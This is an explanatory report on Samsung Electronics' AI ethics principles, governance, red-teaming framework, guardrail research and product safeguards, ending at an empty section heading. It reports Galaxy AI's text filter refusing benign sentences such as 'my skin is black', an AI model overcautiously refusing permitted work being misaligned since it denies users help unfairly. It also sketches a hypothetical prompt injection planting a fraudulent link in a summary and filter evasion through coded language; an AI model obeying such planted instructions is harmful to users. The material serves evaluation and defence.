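# Samsung Electronics' AI ethics principles and AI governance

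## What the principles say and where they came from

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean maker of consumer electronics and computer chips, based in Suwon. Its two divisions operate independently. Device eXperience sells products such as phones, televisions, refrigerators, washing machines, computers and network equipment. Device Solutions makes memory chips and phone processors, and manufactures chips to order for other companies. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2024* (2024) lists 267,860 employees and operations in 76 countries in 2023. The device division had sales of about 170 trillion won and the chip division about 67 trillion, but the figures overlap because each includes sales to the other division.

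Most people encounter Samsung's AI as Bixby, Samsung Gauss or Galaxy AI. Bixby is a voice assistant on phones and some appliances. Samsung Gauss is the company's family of generative AI models, which produce new content such as text or images. Galaxy AI is the brand name for AI features on Galaxy phones, tablets and other devices, and some of those features run on other companies' models. Some of this AI is on-device, meaning it runs on the user's phone or appliance rather than a remote server. Samsung also builds machine learning into household goods, such as a washer that learns its owner's habits. Any rules the company writes for AI therefore have to suit both household appliances and models that generate text.

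A corporate AI ethics principle is a company's published statement of how it intends to build and use AI. It is not law, and no regulator enforces it as such. It binds people inside the company only to the extent that internal rules apply it, through guidelines, checklists, compulsory training, or a body that reviews the work. Samsung's principles cover all employees "in developing and using AI". Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles* describes how the company puts them into practice, including through self-assessment checklists and an AI Governance Council, a cross-department body that oversees use of the principles.

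### Origins

Samsung's first public step on AI ethics came in 2018, when it joined the Partnership on AI, an international non-profit coalition in which companies and other organisations work out good practice for AI. Within months, it unveiled its own AI principles at CES 2019, the consumer electronics trade show. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2019* (2019) lists the unveiling as number 26 of fifty achievements marking the company's fiftieth anniversary. A later Asia Business Daily article, *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*, also dates the principles to 2019.

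In the 2019 report, Samsung named fairness, accountability and transparency as its principles and promised internal guidelines and training, but did not explain what the principles required. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2020* (2020) listed three commitments under each principle. Every revision since has kept this structure of three principles and nine commitments.

In 2019 Samsung described taking part in the Partnership on AI's working groups on safer AI, and it cited its membership again in its 2020, 2021 and 2022 reports. Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, a global policy document that dates from 2024 or later, has a section on partnerships that lists two Korean standardisation forums but not the Partnership. The omission is only weak evidence that Samsung has left, since there could be many other reasons for it, but the current policy does not show that Samsung is still a member.

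### Two texts in circulation

Samsung now has two versions of the nine commitments online. One is on an undated page of its American website, *AI Ethics*, and the other is on its global sustainability site, where Samsung lists the last update as 26 June 2026. The wording differs significantly in places. For example, the American page reads "AI will be explainable for users to understand its decision or recommendation", while the global version reads "We support AI that is explainable". Both versions limit this commitment to what the technology allows.

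The American text is the older one. Its nine commitments match the 2020 report word for word, and only the introduction has changed slightly, with one of Samsung's AI slogans going from "Always Learning" to "Always Getting Better". On the same page, Samsung still says it plans to promote awareness of AI ethics through training, although its *Sustainability Report 2021* (2021) states that it had already trained the staff of its Cambridge AI centre in July 2020. The global text refers to Samsung's Global Human Rights Principles, which Samsung says it announced in February 2023, so the current global wording cannot be older than that.

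The older text is still available, however. The OECD's *Samsung Principles for AI Ethics*, an entry in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, repeats the American introduction, while *Tech for All*, on Samsung's Austrian site, has the newer one. Customers may therefore read different promises depending on which page they find.

The wording did not move steadily from one version to the other. In the 2021 report, Samsung put "the company will strive to" in front of all three fairness commitments and two of the three accountability commitments, but left the transparency commitments unchanged. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2022* (2022) returned to the firmer 2020 wording. The company explained neither change on the AI ethics pages of those reports. Some of the differences may come from translation, since the English is rough in places, and not every change of verb should be read as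 a policy decision. The global text, though, is a more thorough rewrite, and it softens the commitments more consistently.

| Commitment | Samsung in 2020 | Samsung in June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: values | "will apply" equality and diversity throughout the life cycle | "support" human rights, fairness and diversity throughout it | Weaker verb, wider scope |
| Fairness: bias | "will not encourage or propagate" unfair bias | "are committed not to reinforcing or propagating" it | About the same |
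| Fairness: access | "will endeavor" to give all users easy access | "endeavor" to do so | About the same |
| Transparency: disclosure | Users "will be aware" that they are dealing with AI | "We enable users to be aware" of it | Weaker headline, firmer detail |
| Transparency: explanation | AI "will be explainable", where feasible | "We support" explainable AI, where feasible | Weaker |
| Transparency: personal data | Collection and use "will be transparent" | "We support protecting" users' privacy | Vaguer headline, more duties below it |
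| Accountability: responsibility | "will apply" social and ethical responsibility | "strive to fulfill" social responsibility | Weaker |
| Accountability: security | AI "will be adequately protected" | "strive to ensure" that it is safe and secure | Weaker verb, safety added |
| Accountability: society | "will work to benefit society" | "strive to foster a corporate culture" of contributing | Weaker |

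What anyone could check depends on the verbs. A tester can check whether users understand a product's recommendations and report a failure, but a company can "support" explainable AI by paying for research on it while selling products that explain nothing. However, Samsung now explains each commitment in a paragraph below it, which the 2020 text did not do, and several of these paragraphs are more demanding than their headlines.

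### Fairness

The first fairness commitment covers the whole AI lifecycle, from collecting data and training a model to running the finished service. In the older text, Samsung made a general promise about equality and diversity. It now ties the commitment to the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do to avoid harming people's rights, and to the International Bill of Human Rights. Samsung also lists grounds on which it will work to avoid discrimination, including gender, ethnicity, nationality, income, sexual orientation, and political or religious belief. The list is probably the most useful addition for developers, because it gives them specific groups whose results they can compare.

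Samsung commits to minimising bias, meaning a systematic tilt against some group, from data collection onward, and to supporting research on tools that detect and remove it. Aiming to minimise bias rather than eliminate it is realistic, but Samsung sets no level at which the remaining bias would be too much to release a product.

The third commitment is to AI that people can use regardless of physical ability, gender or other factors, which can conflict with other goals. In the 2022 report, Kim Tae-hyung, a Samsung software quality manager, gave the example of blocking the recognition of children's speech, which might seem safer for some products but might also amount to discrimination against children. Kim concluded that such questions have no single correct answer. The principles do not provide one either, since Samsung has published no order of priority among the nine commitments.

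### Transparency

Disclosure is the clearest of the nine duties. In 2020, Samsung promised that users would know they are dealing with AI, but in the current wording it promises only to make that possible. Samsung is firmer in the explanation below that wording, where it states that AI should not represent itself as a human and that the company will notify users that a product or service uses AI. Developers can implement both requirements, and outsiders can check whether they have done so.

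The explainability principle has weakened the most. Under the 2020 commitment, users should be able to understand a particular decision or recommendation. In the current text, Samsung says it will try to explain the AI's purpose, functions and limitations in language that users understand. If an assistant recommended one restaurant over another, the old wording would lead the user to expect some account of why. A general notice that the assistant makes recommendations, and sometimes gets them wrong, would satisfy the new wording. The older promise is very hard to keep with large generative models, so the change may simply be honest, but it still commits Samsung to less. The American page does not reflect the change.

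Samsung's commitments on personal data, by contrast, have mostly become stronger. The 2020 text promised only that the process of collecting and using data would be transparent. The current headline, supporting the protection of privacy, is vaguer, but in the paragraph below it Samsung states, without "strive" or "support", that it collects and uses the minimum amount of data and respects users' choices. Data minimisation, which was missing from the earlier AI principles, constrains developers because they have to justify each item they collect.

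Under the same principle, the global policy document also requires developers to fill in two standard forms. A model card records how a model was built and tested, and a data card records where a dataset came from and what is in it. Both are internal records, and Samsung does not promise in the policy to show them to users.

### Accountability

Samsung's three commitments under accountability are broader and softer than the word's ordinary meaning, that somebody answers for what goes wrong. The first is social responsibility, which for a developer means following the employee guidelines, taking the training and assessing one's own project for ethical problems. The 2020 wording was "social and ethical responsibility", but dropping "ethical" probably matters little because the whole document is titled AI ethics.

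Security is the most concrete of the three. In 2020 Samsung said that AI would be protected against data breaches and cyberattacks. The current commitment adds safety and calls for precautions in proportion to the risk an AI may pose, so a washing machine and a text-writing model need not go through the same checks. The policy document had the garbled phrase "ensure appropriate risk" where the web page now has "appropriate risk prevention". Neither text includes a scale of risk, a subject Samsung took up separately in its AI Safety Framework of February 2025.

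The last commitment has changed from benefiting society to fostering a corporate culture of contributing to society. In practice, this means the company keeps reviewing whether its AI projects could contribute in some way, a standard that almost any product would probably meet.

In its accountability principle, Samsung names no person or office that answers to users for a harmful result, and it offers no way to complain or appeal. The principles also do not rule out any particular use of AI, so a developer has to consult internal guidance to find out whether a given product is prohibited.

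### In and out of the annual report

Samsung's sustainability reports gave AI ethics more space over time. The 2019 report covered it on the same page as the company's research centres. The 2020 and 2021 reports each had a page headed AI Ethics, and the 2022 report had two such pages, one of them a feature on the AI Ethics Council, now called the AI Governance Council.

Samsung's 2024 report no longer had an AI ethics chapter. The company had reorganised the report around a formal assessment of which issues matter most, both to the business and to the world outside it. It started with 115 issues, 92 of them from European reporting standards, cut them to 52 and grouped those under 13 topics. The topics include information security, product safety and accessibility, but not AI. According to the opening letter, the report was designed to be closely connected to a newly launched sustainability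 website. The principles are now on that website, so the subject may have been moved rather than dropped. Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2025) again has no AI ethics chapter, even though generative AI had by then become a selling point of the company's phones.

The move made the principles harder to track over time, because a web page can change without notice and the American one has no date. An annual report has a fixed date and stays as published, and an outside firm reviews the information in it.

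## How Samsung oversees and tests its AI

The principles leave most decisions to the people who apply them, and Samsung has given conflicting accounts of who has the last word.

### Who decides

Samsung's annual report, *A Journey Towards a Sustainable Future* (2026), again has a chapter on AI ethics after two years without one. An AI Strategy Team does much of the daily work, planning AI governance with strategy groups in each business, checking whether they carry it out, and following new regulation abroad. The AI Governance Council brings this team together with the Compliance Team and Samsung Research, the company's central research organisation. The council sets up development processes, gives developers tools and guides, and oversees their work.

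The council must take important findings to someone senior. Samsung names the Sustainability Committee, the board committee for environmental, social and governance matters, in its global policy document, but names a body that the CEO chairs on the web page it updated in June 2026. The 2026 report includes both bodies.

| Document | Name of the council | Who hears its important issues | Role of the CEO's body |
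|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document, 2024 or later | AI Ethics Council | Sustainability Committee of the board | Not mentioned |
| Web page, June 2026 | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Committee, which the CEO chairs | Receives and discusses the issues |
| Annual report, 2026 | Both names | Sustainability Committee of the board | Leads AI governance jointly with the board committee, under the name AI Strategy Council |

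The 2026 report gives the council two names because of a translation error. Samsung's Korean original, *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), uses only "AI Governance Council". Translation cannot explain why the report and the web page describe different reporting lines, because the Korean text also sends the council's issues to the board committee. Both lines may exist, with the CEO's body making decisions and the board committee hearing about them afterwards. But someone who read only the web page would conclude that AI ethics issues go no higher than management.

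A move from the board to management would put AI oversight under a CEO, who can quickly do things the board's Sustainability Committee can't easily do, such as holding back a feature or moving engineers onto a fix. But the CEO also answers for sales and launch dates, while the committee consists of five independent directors who do not run Samsung's businesses. Samsung publishes the committee's agendas and attendance, but its AI pages give no agendas for the AI Strategy Council. Samsung has two chief executives and does not specify which one chairs the council.

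The board committee's records make the older account hard to believe. Samsung's *Sustainability Committee* page lists 18 meetings from 2022 to 2025, nine of them in the last two years, and no agenda item mentions AI, even though Samsung put generative AI on its phones during this period. The directors heard about investor relations, carbon targets, supply-chain rules, workplace safety and, in July 2023, accessibility. In January 2025 they discussed the Quality Innovation Committee, which deals with product defects. The agenda titles are short, so AI could have come up under a broad one such as "Status of stakeholder engagement". But the council probably reported anything important to management instead.

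Samsung has included sustainability indicators in executives' evaluations since 2021. The examples it gives include regulatory compliance and product accessibility, but not AI safety or ethics, so it is unclear whether either affects executives' pay or promotion.

### From data to finished model

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, the five-page document of February 2025, describes how the company checks a model, mainly one that runs on the device. The example below follows Samsung's steps, but the model and everything that happens to it are invented. Suppose a team in the phone business wants a model that summarises long message threads in Korean and English without sending them to a server.

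The team first specifies the data it needs and assesses the data's quality and risks before acquiring any. For the summariser, it would have to decide whether to use real people's messages, and on what terms. Samsung then monitors the acquisition, verifies and records what came in, registers the dataset, and uses a data card to track it from then on. Samsung (2026) gives the public a much less detailed summary of its training datasets, which lists publicly available, licensed or purchased, and synthetic data. The summary does not cover generative AI from third parties.

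The next step is a self-assessment checklist for bias. Samsung states that it discards any data with biased content, for example on race, gender or age, and has a feedback process to keep the same data from coming back. Taken literally, this rule would cause trouble for the summariser, because users will also want summaries of abusive threads, and a model that has never seen one may handle it badly. Discarding offensive messages also doesn't fix an unrepresentative collection. If only a few of the threads come from people over 70, the model may summarise older people's conversations worse, even though no single message is biased. A good checklist would cover this, but Samsung has not published the questions. The developers, who most need the data to pass, also fill in the checklist themselves.

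The model gets its own card, a safety checklist and an assessment against fairness, transparency and accountability. The summariser's card, for example, might record that it sometimes drops the word "not". It is unclear whether anyone checks that teams fill in these cards properly. In the policy document, Samsung promised to monitor the writing of cards. On the web page, it now promises only forms and guidelines, although the 2026 report still includes the monitoring.

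Evaluation and red teaming then run through four phases:

1. **Planning.** The evaluators and developers agree on what could go wrong, what to test and what resources they need.
2. **Analysis and design.** They assess the model's risks, choose public benchmarks and pick other models for comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets evaluators score different models in the same way. The red team works out how an attacker might approach the system and designs hostile tests.
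3. **Evaluation and testing.** They score the model against the comparison models. The red team attacks it by hand and with automated tools, in an isolated environment so that the attacks can't disturb the live product. Developers receive interim reports and can respond.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the evaluators plan a re-assessment. The developers choose a remedy before it takes place, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one.

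The benchmarks cover toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. A summariser can do well on all of them and still turn "I can't come on Friday" into a promise to come, so much depends on the tests that evaluators design for each model. Samsung lists the main generative AI risks it looks for as deliberately induced malfunctions, misuse of output, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and dangerous information. To test the summariser, the red team might hide an instruction in a message to make the model add a fraudulent link to its summary.

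Samsung's framework sets no pass mark for a model that is tested again after retraining. If the trick worked in 40 of 1,000 attempts before retraining and in five afterward, the framework has no rule for what happens next. Comparing the model with others doesn't provide a pass mark, since a model can be safer than others and still be unsafe. It is also unclear whether the re-assessment has to come before release. The option of choosing a safer model "to deploy" suggests that it does, but the name of the phase suggests that the product is already in use.

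Samsung also describes using monitoring and alerts to intervene when an AI service shows signs of bias. The company does not explain how this would work for a summariser that never contacts a server.

Samsung is much more specific about ordinary product quality. In the 2026 report, it describes three checkpoints between early development and mass production, and a monthly committee, chaired by the CEO, that reviews the quality risks of new models. It releases only products that meet every evaluation criterion. Safety is one of those criteria, so a bad red-team result could in principle block a phone's release, but Samsung does not connect its AI testing to this quality process. In its accounts of AI oversight, Samsung does not name the benchmarks or comparison models, and it gives no scores, red-team findings, completed cards or examples of a test delaying or stopping a launch. The process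 is reasonable on paper, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever changed a product.

### The appliance division's certificate

On 15 June 2023 Samsung's home appliance division announced that it was the first in Korea to receive certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Outside auditors check whether the organisation has a policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes, but they do not certify that a particular model is safe. According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean Standards Association assessed how the division managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of data and systems, from planning a product to disposing of it.

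The same article gives some of the most concrete examples of the principles in practice, all from a robot vacuum cleaner. Samsung added more dog breeds to its data as the product reached new regions, so that the vacuum would recognise more than the breeds common in one market. Only the user could see what the vacuum had recognised, and Samsung kept the information for no more than 24 hours. These are Samsung's own examples, and the article does not link them to anything the auditors tested.

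The certificate doesn't cover the phone, television, network or chip businesses, though much of Samsung's generative AI reaches the public through Galaxy phones. The audit came about 20 months before the AI Safety Framework, so it could not have assessed that document.

The final version of ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, six months after the award, so the association must have worked from a draft. Neither Samsung nor Asia Business Daily identifies the draft, which makes it hard to judge how closely the audit matched the final standard. Certificates of this kind normally last three years. Samsung's page of 26 June 2026 mentions the 2023 award but no renewal or later audit against the final standard.

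### Training and the use of chatbots at work

Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024. The training covers regulation, international trends and the company's guidelines, and Samsung has added special courses for its AI experts. Samsung does not say how long the course is or how many people have finished it, although its latest annual report lists 272,969 completions for general compliance training.

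Samsung's training in how to use AI is separate from its ethics training. By April 2025, everyone in the device division had completed two levels of training on generative AI basics and prompt writing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Drives Work Innovation Through Employee AI Training*. Those courses teach skills, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the ethics training works.

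In 2023, Samsung's chip division found three cases in which engineers had put sensitive company information into ChatGPT, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). One engineer had uploaded internal source code to check it for errors, KED Global reported.

The company announced restrictions in a memo on 1 May. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Samsung feared data sent to outside chatbots would be stored on other companies' servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it, and might reach other users. In an internal survey the month before, 65% of respondents had called such services a security risk. Gordon (2023) reported that employees who broke the rules risked dismissal.

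The device division's rules, as reported by KED Global, barred staff from using ChatGPT, Google Bard or Bing's chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Elsewhere, staff could still use generative AI if they entered no company information and no work-related personal information. Later accounts often call this a complete ban, which slightly overstates it. Samsung said the measure was temporary and would last until it had a secure way to use such tools.

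That took about three years. After a trial with some 2,500 employees, the device division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff on 12 June 2026. Samsung Gauss stays in use because it connects to the company's internal systems, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). The chip division had not yet set a date. Nine days after the launch, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a wider agreement covering device staff worldwide and every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, including chip engineers. The next day, *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (Han, 2026) reported that the first rollout was still for the device division only.

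Samsung chose business versions of these tools, with data protection and controls over who can use what. This partly addresses the concern in the 2023 memo, but the data still leaves Samsung, and an engineer can still paste in source code. The company now relies on contracts, access controls and staff rules to limit the damage.

A day before the external generative AI tools launched, Samsung was still planning detailed policies for different jobs and a security framework to manage the risk, according to Kim (2026), in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*. Samsung has not published a list of what employees may and may not enter into the tools. Days after the launch, 서 (2026) reported in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* that 15 Samsung companies were recruiting security staff as AI took on more of their employees' tasks.

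## What reaches users of Bixby, Gauss and Galaxy AI

Samsung publishes so little about what its internal checks find that the products themselves are better evidence of how it applies its principles.

### Bixby's sensitive-word system

Bixby has the safeguard that Samsung describes in most detail, a system meant to stop the assistant from reinforcing unfair bias. In its 2026 annual report, Samsung breaks the system into five steps:

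1. **Policy.** Samsung sets rules on sensitive words that take account of each country's laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment.
2. **Database.** It collects words under headings such as philosophy, religion, nationality, race, gender, crime, current issues and emergencies.
3. **Recognition engine.** Developers build software that finds these words in use, and Samsung updates the database periodically.
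4. **Verification.** Testers search for sensitive words to see whether the engine recognises them.
5. **Operation.** Once the service is live, Samsung watches for problems involving sensitive words and responds to them.

Samsung does not explain what Bixby does when the engine finds a match. Bixby could refuse, change the subject or give a prepared answer. Refusal can't be the only option, because the database includes emergencies, and someone who mentions a fire or an assault needs help.

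A word list is good at catching slurs and the names of disputed places or people. It is fast and predictable, and if a word suddenly becomes offensive, Samsung can add it without retraining a model. Samsung can also use the list to handle the same word differently in Korea and in France.

Word matching misses offensive questions that contain no offensive words, such as "Which nationality makes the worst drivers?" People also change their vocabulary to get past filters. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how harmful speech online shifts to coded language and new targets as moderators adapt. The search tests in the fourth step do little about this, because they check whether the engine finds listed words, not which words the list lacks.

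An early dispute over Bixby involved this kind of bias. In July 2017 Samsung removed hashtags it had used to describe Bixby's male and female voices. They included "cheerful", which no list of sensitive words would contain. A critic in *Samsung adds removes sexist bixby descriptor tags*, a copy of a Verge article, accepted that the word was positive but objected to the gender stereotype behind the tags.

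The word list suited the old Bixby better than the new one. In an interview published by Samsung (2026), Jisun Park, who heads its language AI team, explained that Bixby used to classify a request and run a preset scenario. Since the relaunch on 31 March 2026, a large language model has interpreted each request and planned how to carry it out, using the phone's functions as needed. Bixby also uses the open web to answer questions. Samsung can no longer review the possible answers in advance, and even a polite question can get a biased reply. Samsung's 2026 report, published after the relaunch, still describes only the word system for Bixby. Samsung may well have added other safeguards, but it has not described them to customers.

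### Samsung Gauss and its missing safety record

Samsung presented Gauss at its AI Forum in November 2023. The Decoder reported that Gauss consisted of three models, one for language, one for writing software and one for images. Employees were the first users. According to Verdict, Samsung announced its AI Red Team, which does safety testing, at the same event.

A second generation of Gauss followed in November 2024. A year later Samsung had Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash. *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025) described two internal uses: a drag-and-drop tool that staff use to build AI agents, and Sirius, a search service for company knowledge that can read text, tables and images.

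The next Gauss models may reach customers more directly. Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) reported that test code for Samsung's phone software mentions Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B and several larger models. The code also checks whether a Gauss file is on the phone, which suggests that at least one version will run there. Samsung has not announced these models or explained what each would do.

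Samsung does not appear to have published a model card, a benchmark score or a red-team result for any version of Gauss. This mattered less when the users were Samsung's engineers. If Gauss 4 summarises customers' messages, the customers will be unable to find out how often the summaries contain made-up information, or whether the model works worse in Korean than in English.

### Guardrails small enough for a phone

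Samsung's researchers have been more open than its product teams. Some of them work on guardrails, separate checks that flag harmful content in a user's request or a model's reply. A guardrail is trained on labelled examples and, unlike a word list, can assess a whole sentence. But it is usually a language model itself, and a phone has little memory to spare for a second one.

Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, got round this by reusing the chat model already on the phone. The team, from Samsung's research institute in the UK, froze the chat model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, and added small matrices to some of them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

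$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and $r$ sets the size of the added matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With $r = 32$, the value the team used, $A$ and $B$ together hold 64,000. Training changes only these additions and a small output layer that gives a harm score. To check a message, the phone switches the additions on. To write a reply, it switches them off and has the original chat model back, so the guardrail cannot make the answers worse.

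The team tested the method on 3,021 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled as safe or as falling into one or more of 14 harm categories. It compared the results with those of Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta.

| Guardrail | Extra parameters | Harmful pairs caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on a 1-billion-parameter chat model | 3 million | 85% | 16% |
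| LoRA-Guard on an 8-billion-parameter chat model | 10 million | 88% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 1 billion | 49% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, large | 8 billion | 52% | 3% |

LoRA-Guard does save memory, but its comparison with Llama Guard 3 was uneven because only LoRA-Guard had trained on other examples from the same dataset. The false alarms would also be a problem in a product, since people would quickly get annoyed if their phone flagged one in six harmless exchanges. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harm. The chat models were Meta's, not Gauss, and Samsung has not said whether any Galaxy phone uses the method.

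A second team, with members from Samsung's Indian research institute, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 prompts, 500 of them attempts to get past a guardrail. *Efficient LoRA-Based Guardrail Models for Safe LLM Deployment on Consumer GPUs* (Ahamed, Ravindra and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model classified 98.4% of test prompts correctly and let 1.57% of the unsafe ones through. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so new kinds of attack would probably get through more often. Each check took 0.13 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which doesn't show how the model would run on a phone.

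Both guardrails check text, but the new Bixby also takes actions. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a study from outside Samsung, presents a guardrail for AI agents that operate a phone's apps. The guardrail keeps a running record of what the user authorised, so it can detect at the ninth step that money is about to go to someone other than the person named at the second. It stopped 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. A typical check took 4.7 seconds on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a recent high-end phone chip, and few people would wait that long before every tap. A phone maker that wants this kind of protection today therefore has to accept delays, send screens to a server or limit what the agent may do.

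### How Galaxy AI marks images

Samsung promises to tell users when a product uses AI, and it also labels AI-edited pictures for the people who see them. When someone edits a photo with Galaxy AI, the phone prints "AI-generated content" in a corner of the image. Starting with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, the phone also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Samsung joined that January (Watson, 2025, *Samsung's Galaxy S25 to support AI image provenance*).

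The record lists the device, the time and the AI tool. The phone signs it cryptographically, so any later change breaks the signature. Users can read the record by tapping a small "cr" button in Samsung's Gallery app. Samsung first listed five features that might add the record: Generative Edit, Sketch to Image, Portrait Studio, Drawing Assist and AI stickers. In August 2025 it extended the system to all its phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, according to SamMobile (2025).

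PhoneArena called the information hard to tamper with, but Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025) pointed out that anyone can delete the record with a free tool such as exiftool. Both are right, because a signature exposes a forged record but can't stop someone from removing it. Users can just as easily crop out the visible label, which sits in a corner. An unmarked picture may therefore still have been edited with AI. Android Authority also found that Samsung's signing certificate was still unverified in February 2025, so a website that checks these records could not confirm that Samsung had issued them.

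In *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* (2025), PetaPixel criticized Samsung for labeling the wrong pictures. It argued that real photographs need credentials as much as AI images do, because photographers may have to prove that their pictures are genuine. It also found that Samsung's AI tool adds the same watermark for removing lens flare as for inventing part of a scene. People who see the label on barely changed photos may learn to ignore it.

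A Galaxy phone's camera can alter a picture before anyone edits it. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos blurred an image of the moon until the craters disappeared, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the screen with a Galaxy phone, and the resulting photo showed craters. Samsung replied the same month that its Scene Optimizer recognises the moon, combines several frames and uses a deep-learning model to bring out detail. It denied placing another image over the photo, told users how to turn the feature off and promised to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it.

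Samsung's denial and the user's result can both be true, because a model that has learned what the moon looks like can add plausible craters without copying any one picture. But the added detail was not in what the user photographed, and the photo had no label to indicate this. The five features on Samsung's 2025 list are all tools for editing or creating images, so the list would not have covered the moon photos either.

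### A filter that objected to "black"

Galaxy AI also filters text, and an outside test found that it treated skin colors unfairly. In February 2025 a Reddit user reported that the spelling and grammar checker accepted "my skin is white" but refused "my skin is black" as possibly inappropriate. A journalist repeated the test for Android Authority's *Samsung's inconsistent Galaxy AI content filter is causing some odd problems* (2025) and got the same result, and also found that the checker accepted "my skin is brown". In sentences about another person's skin, the filter accepted "brown" but refused both "black" and "white".

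The test used only a handful of sentences, but that was enough to show that a Black user could not get help with a sentence that a white user could. Samsung's fairness principle names ethnicity, and the company describes monitoring that should catch bias in a live service, but a customer caught this case. Android Authority asked Samsung for comment, and its article contains no reply. Earlier complaints were about simple overcaution. For example, one parent could not use the word "poop" in a message to a child's doctor.

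### Keeping data on the phone

Galaxy phones have a setting that limits Galaxy AI to processing on the device. Features that can run locally, such as call translation with downloaded languages, still work, but those that need a server, such as Generative Edit, do not. The setting is one of the clearest ways Samsung keeps its privacy commitment to respect users' choices, though people have to find it and give up some features they paid for.

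Two other protections cover data stored on the phone, but not requests the user sends to a server. Knox Vault is a separate processor and memory that hold passwords, fingerprint data and encryption keys, so an attacker who takes over the main system still can't read them. Knox Enhanced Encrypted Protection (KEEP), which Samsung introduced in July 2025, gives each app its own encrypted storage for sensitive information that other apps can't access. It protects what Galaxy AI learns about a person's habits.

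Assistants make this separation harder to maintain because they are most useful when they combine information. Gizchina found a hidden weather feature that may use data from other apps to detect that the user is about to travel. Most of Bixby's components run in the cloud, according to Samsung Research's *Samsung R&D Institute Japan Special Interview Report*. In its *Bixby U.S. Privacy Notice*, Samsung lists voice recordings, touch inputs and Bixby's answers among the data it collects. Under Samsung's *Bixby Privacy Notice* for the UK, people may review the recordings to improve speech recognition only if the user opts in.

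### Who answers for another company's model

Lee (2026) reported in *Choose the AI You Want* that the Galaxy S26 offers Bixby, Google's Gemini and Perplexity side by side. The boundaries between them are not obvious to users. For instance, Bixby's web answers come from Perplexity, according to Ofonagoro's *Samsung Upgrades Bixby With Natural Language AI, Perplexity Integration*. Someone who gets a false answer from Bixby might reasonably blame Samsung, Perplexity or the website Perplexity found.

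Samsung states in a footnote to its announcement about partner agents that it makes no "promises, assurances or guarantees" that AI output is accurate, complete or reliable. The disclaimer covers AI features in general, including Samsung's own. Such disclaimers are common in the industry, but this one is hard to reconcile with Samsung's accountability principle.

EU law is more definite, because the AI Act defines the provider of an AI system as whoever puts it on the market under its own name, even if another company developed it. Samsung would therefore probably be the provider of a Galaxy AI feature that runs on Google's model, while Google keeps separate duties for the model. The Gemini app carries Google's name, so Google would be its provider.

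### What Korean and EU law require

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. A company that offers a product or service using generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output as AI-generated. If people could mistake an image, video or sound for the real thing, the company must make the notice clear enough for them to recognise. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. For a company of Samsung's size, damage to its reputation would matter far more than the fine.

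The EU's duties are more technical and its penalties much larger, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form, and the marking must be as robust as is technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the original. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its transparency rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so older Galaxy features may have a later deadline for marking their output.

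Content Credentials give Samsung a head start on machine-readable marking, but a free tool can delete them, so they are unlikely to count as "robust". Google suggests combining them with watermarks such as its own SynthID, which hides a signal in the content itself. Text is a bigger gap, because all five features on Samsung's original list produce images. The exemption for standard editing would probably cover a spelling correction but not a whole email that the phone composes.

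| Samsung's voluntary promise | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Legal duty for generative AI | Legal duty unless it is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated images | Legal duty | Legal duty, in machine-readable form |
| Explain what the AI does and why | Only for high-impact uses, such as medical care or lending | Only for some high-risk uses |
| Keep a voice assistant from giving biased answers | No specific duty in the AI Basic Act | No specific duty in the AI Act |

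Samsung's softer wording on disclosure now makes little practical difference in Korea and the EU, because the law there sets a minimum. The wording still matters for explanations and for bias in everyday products, where customers mostly have to rely on Samsung's own promises.

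## The Seoul commitments and Samsung's published framework

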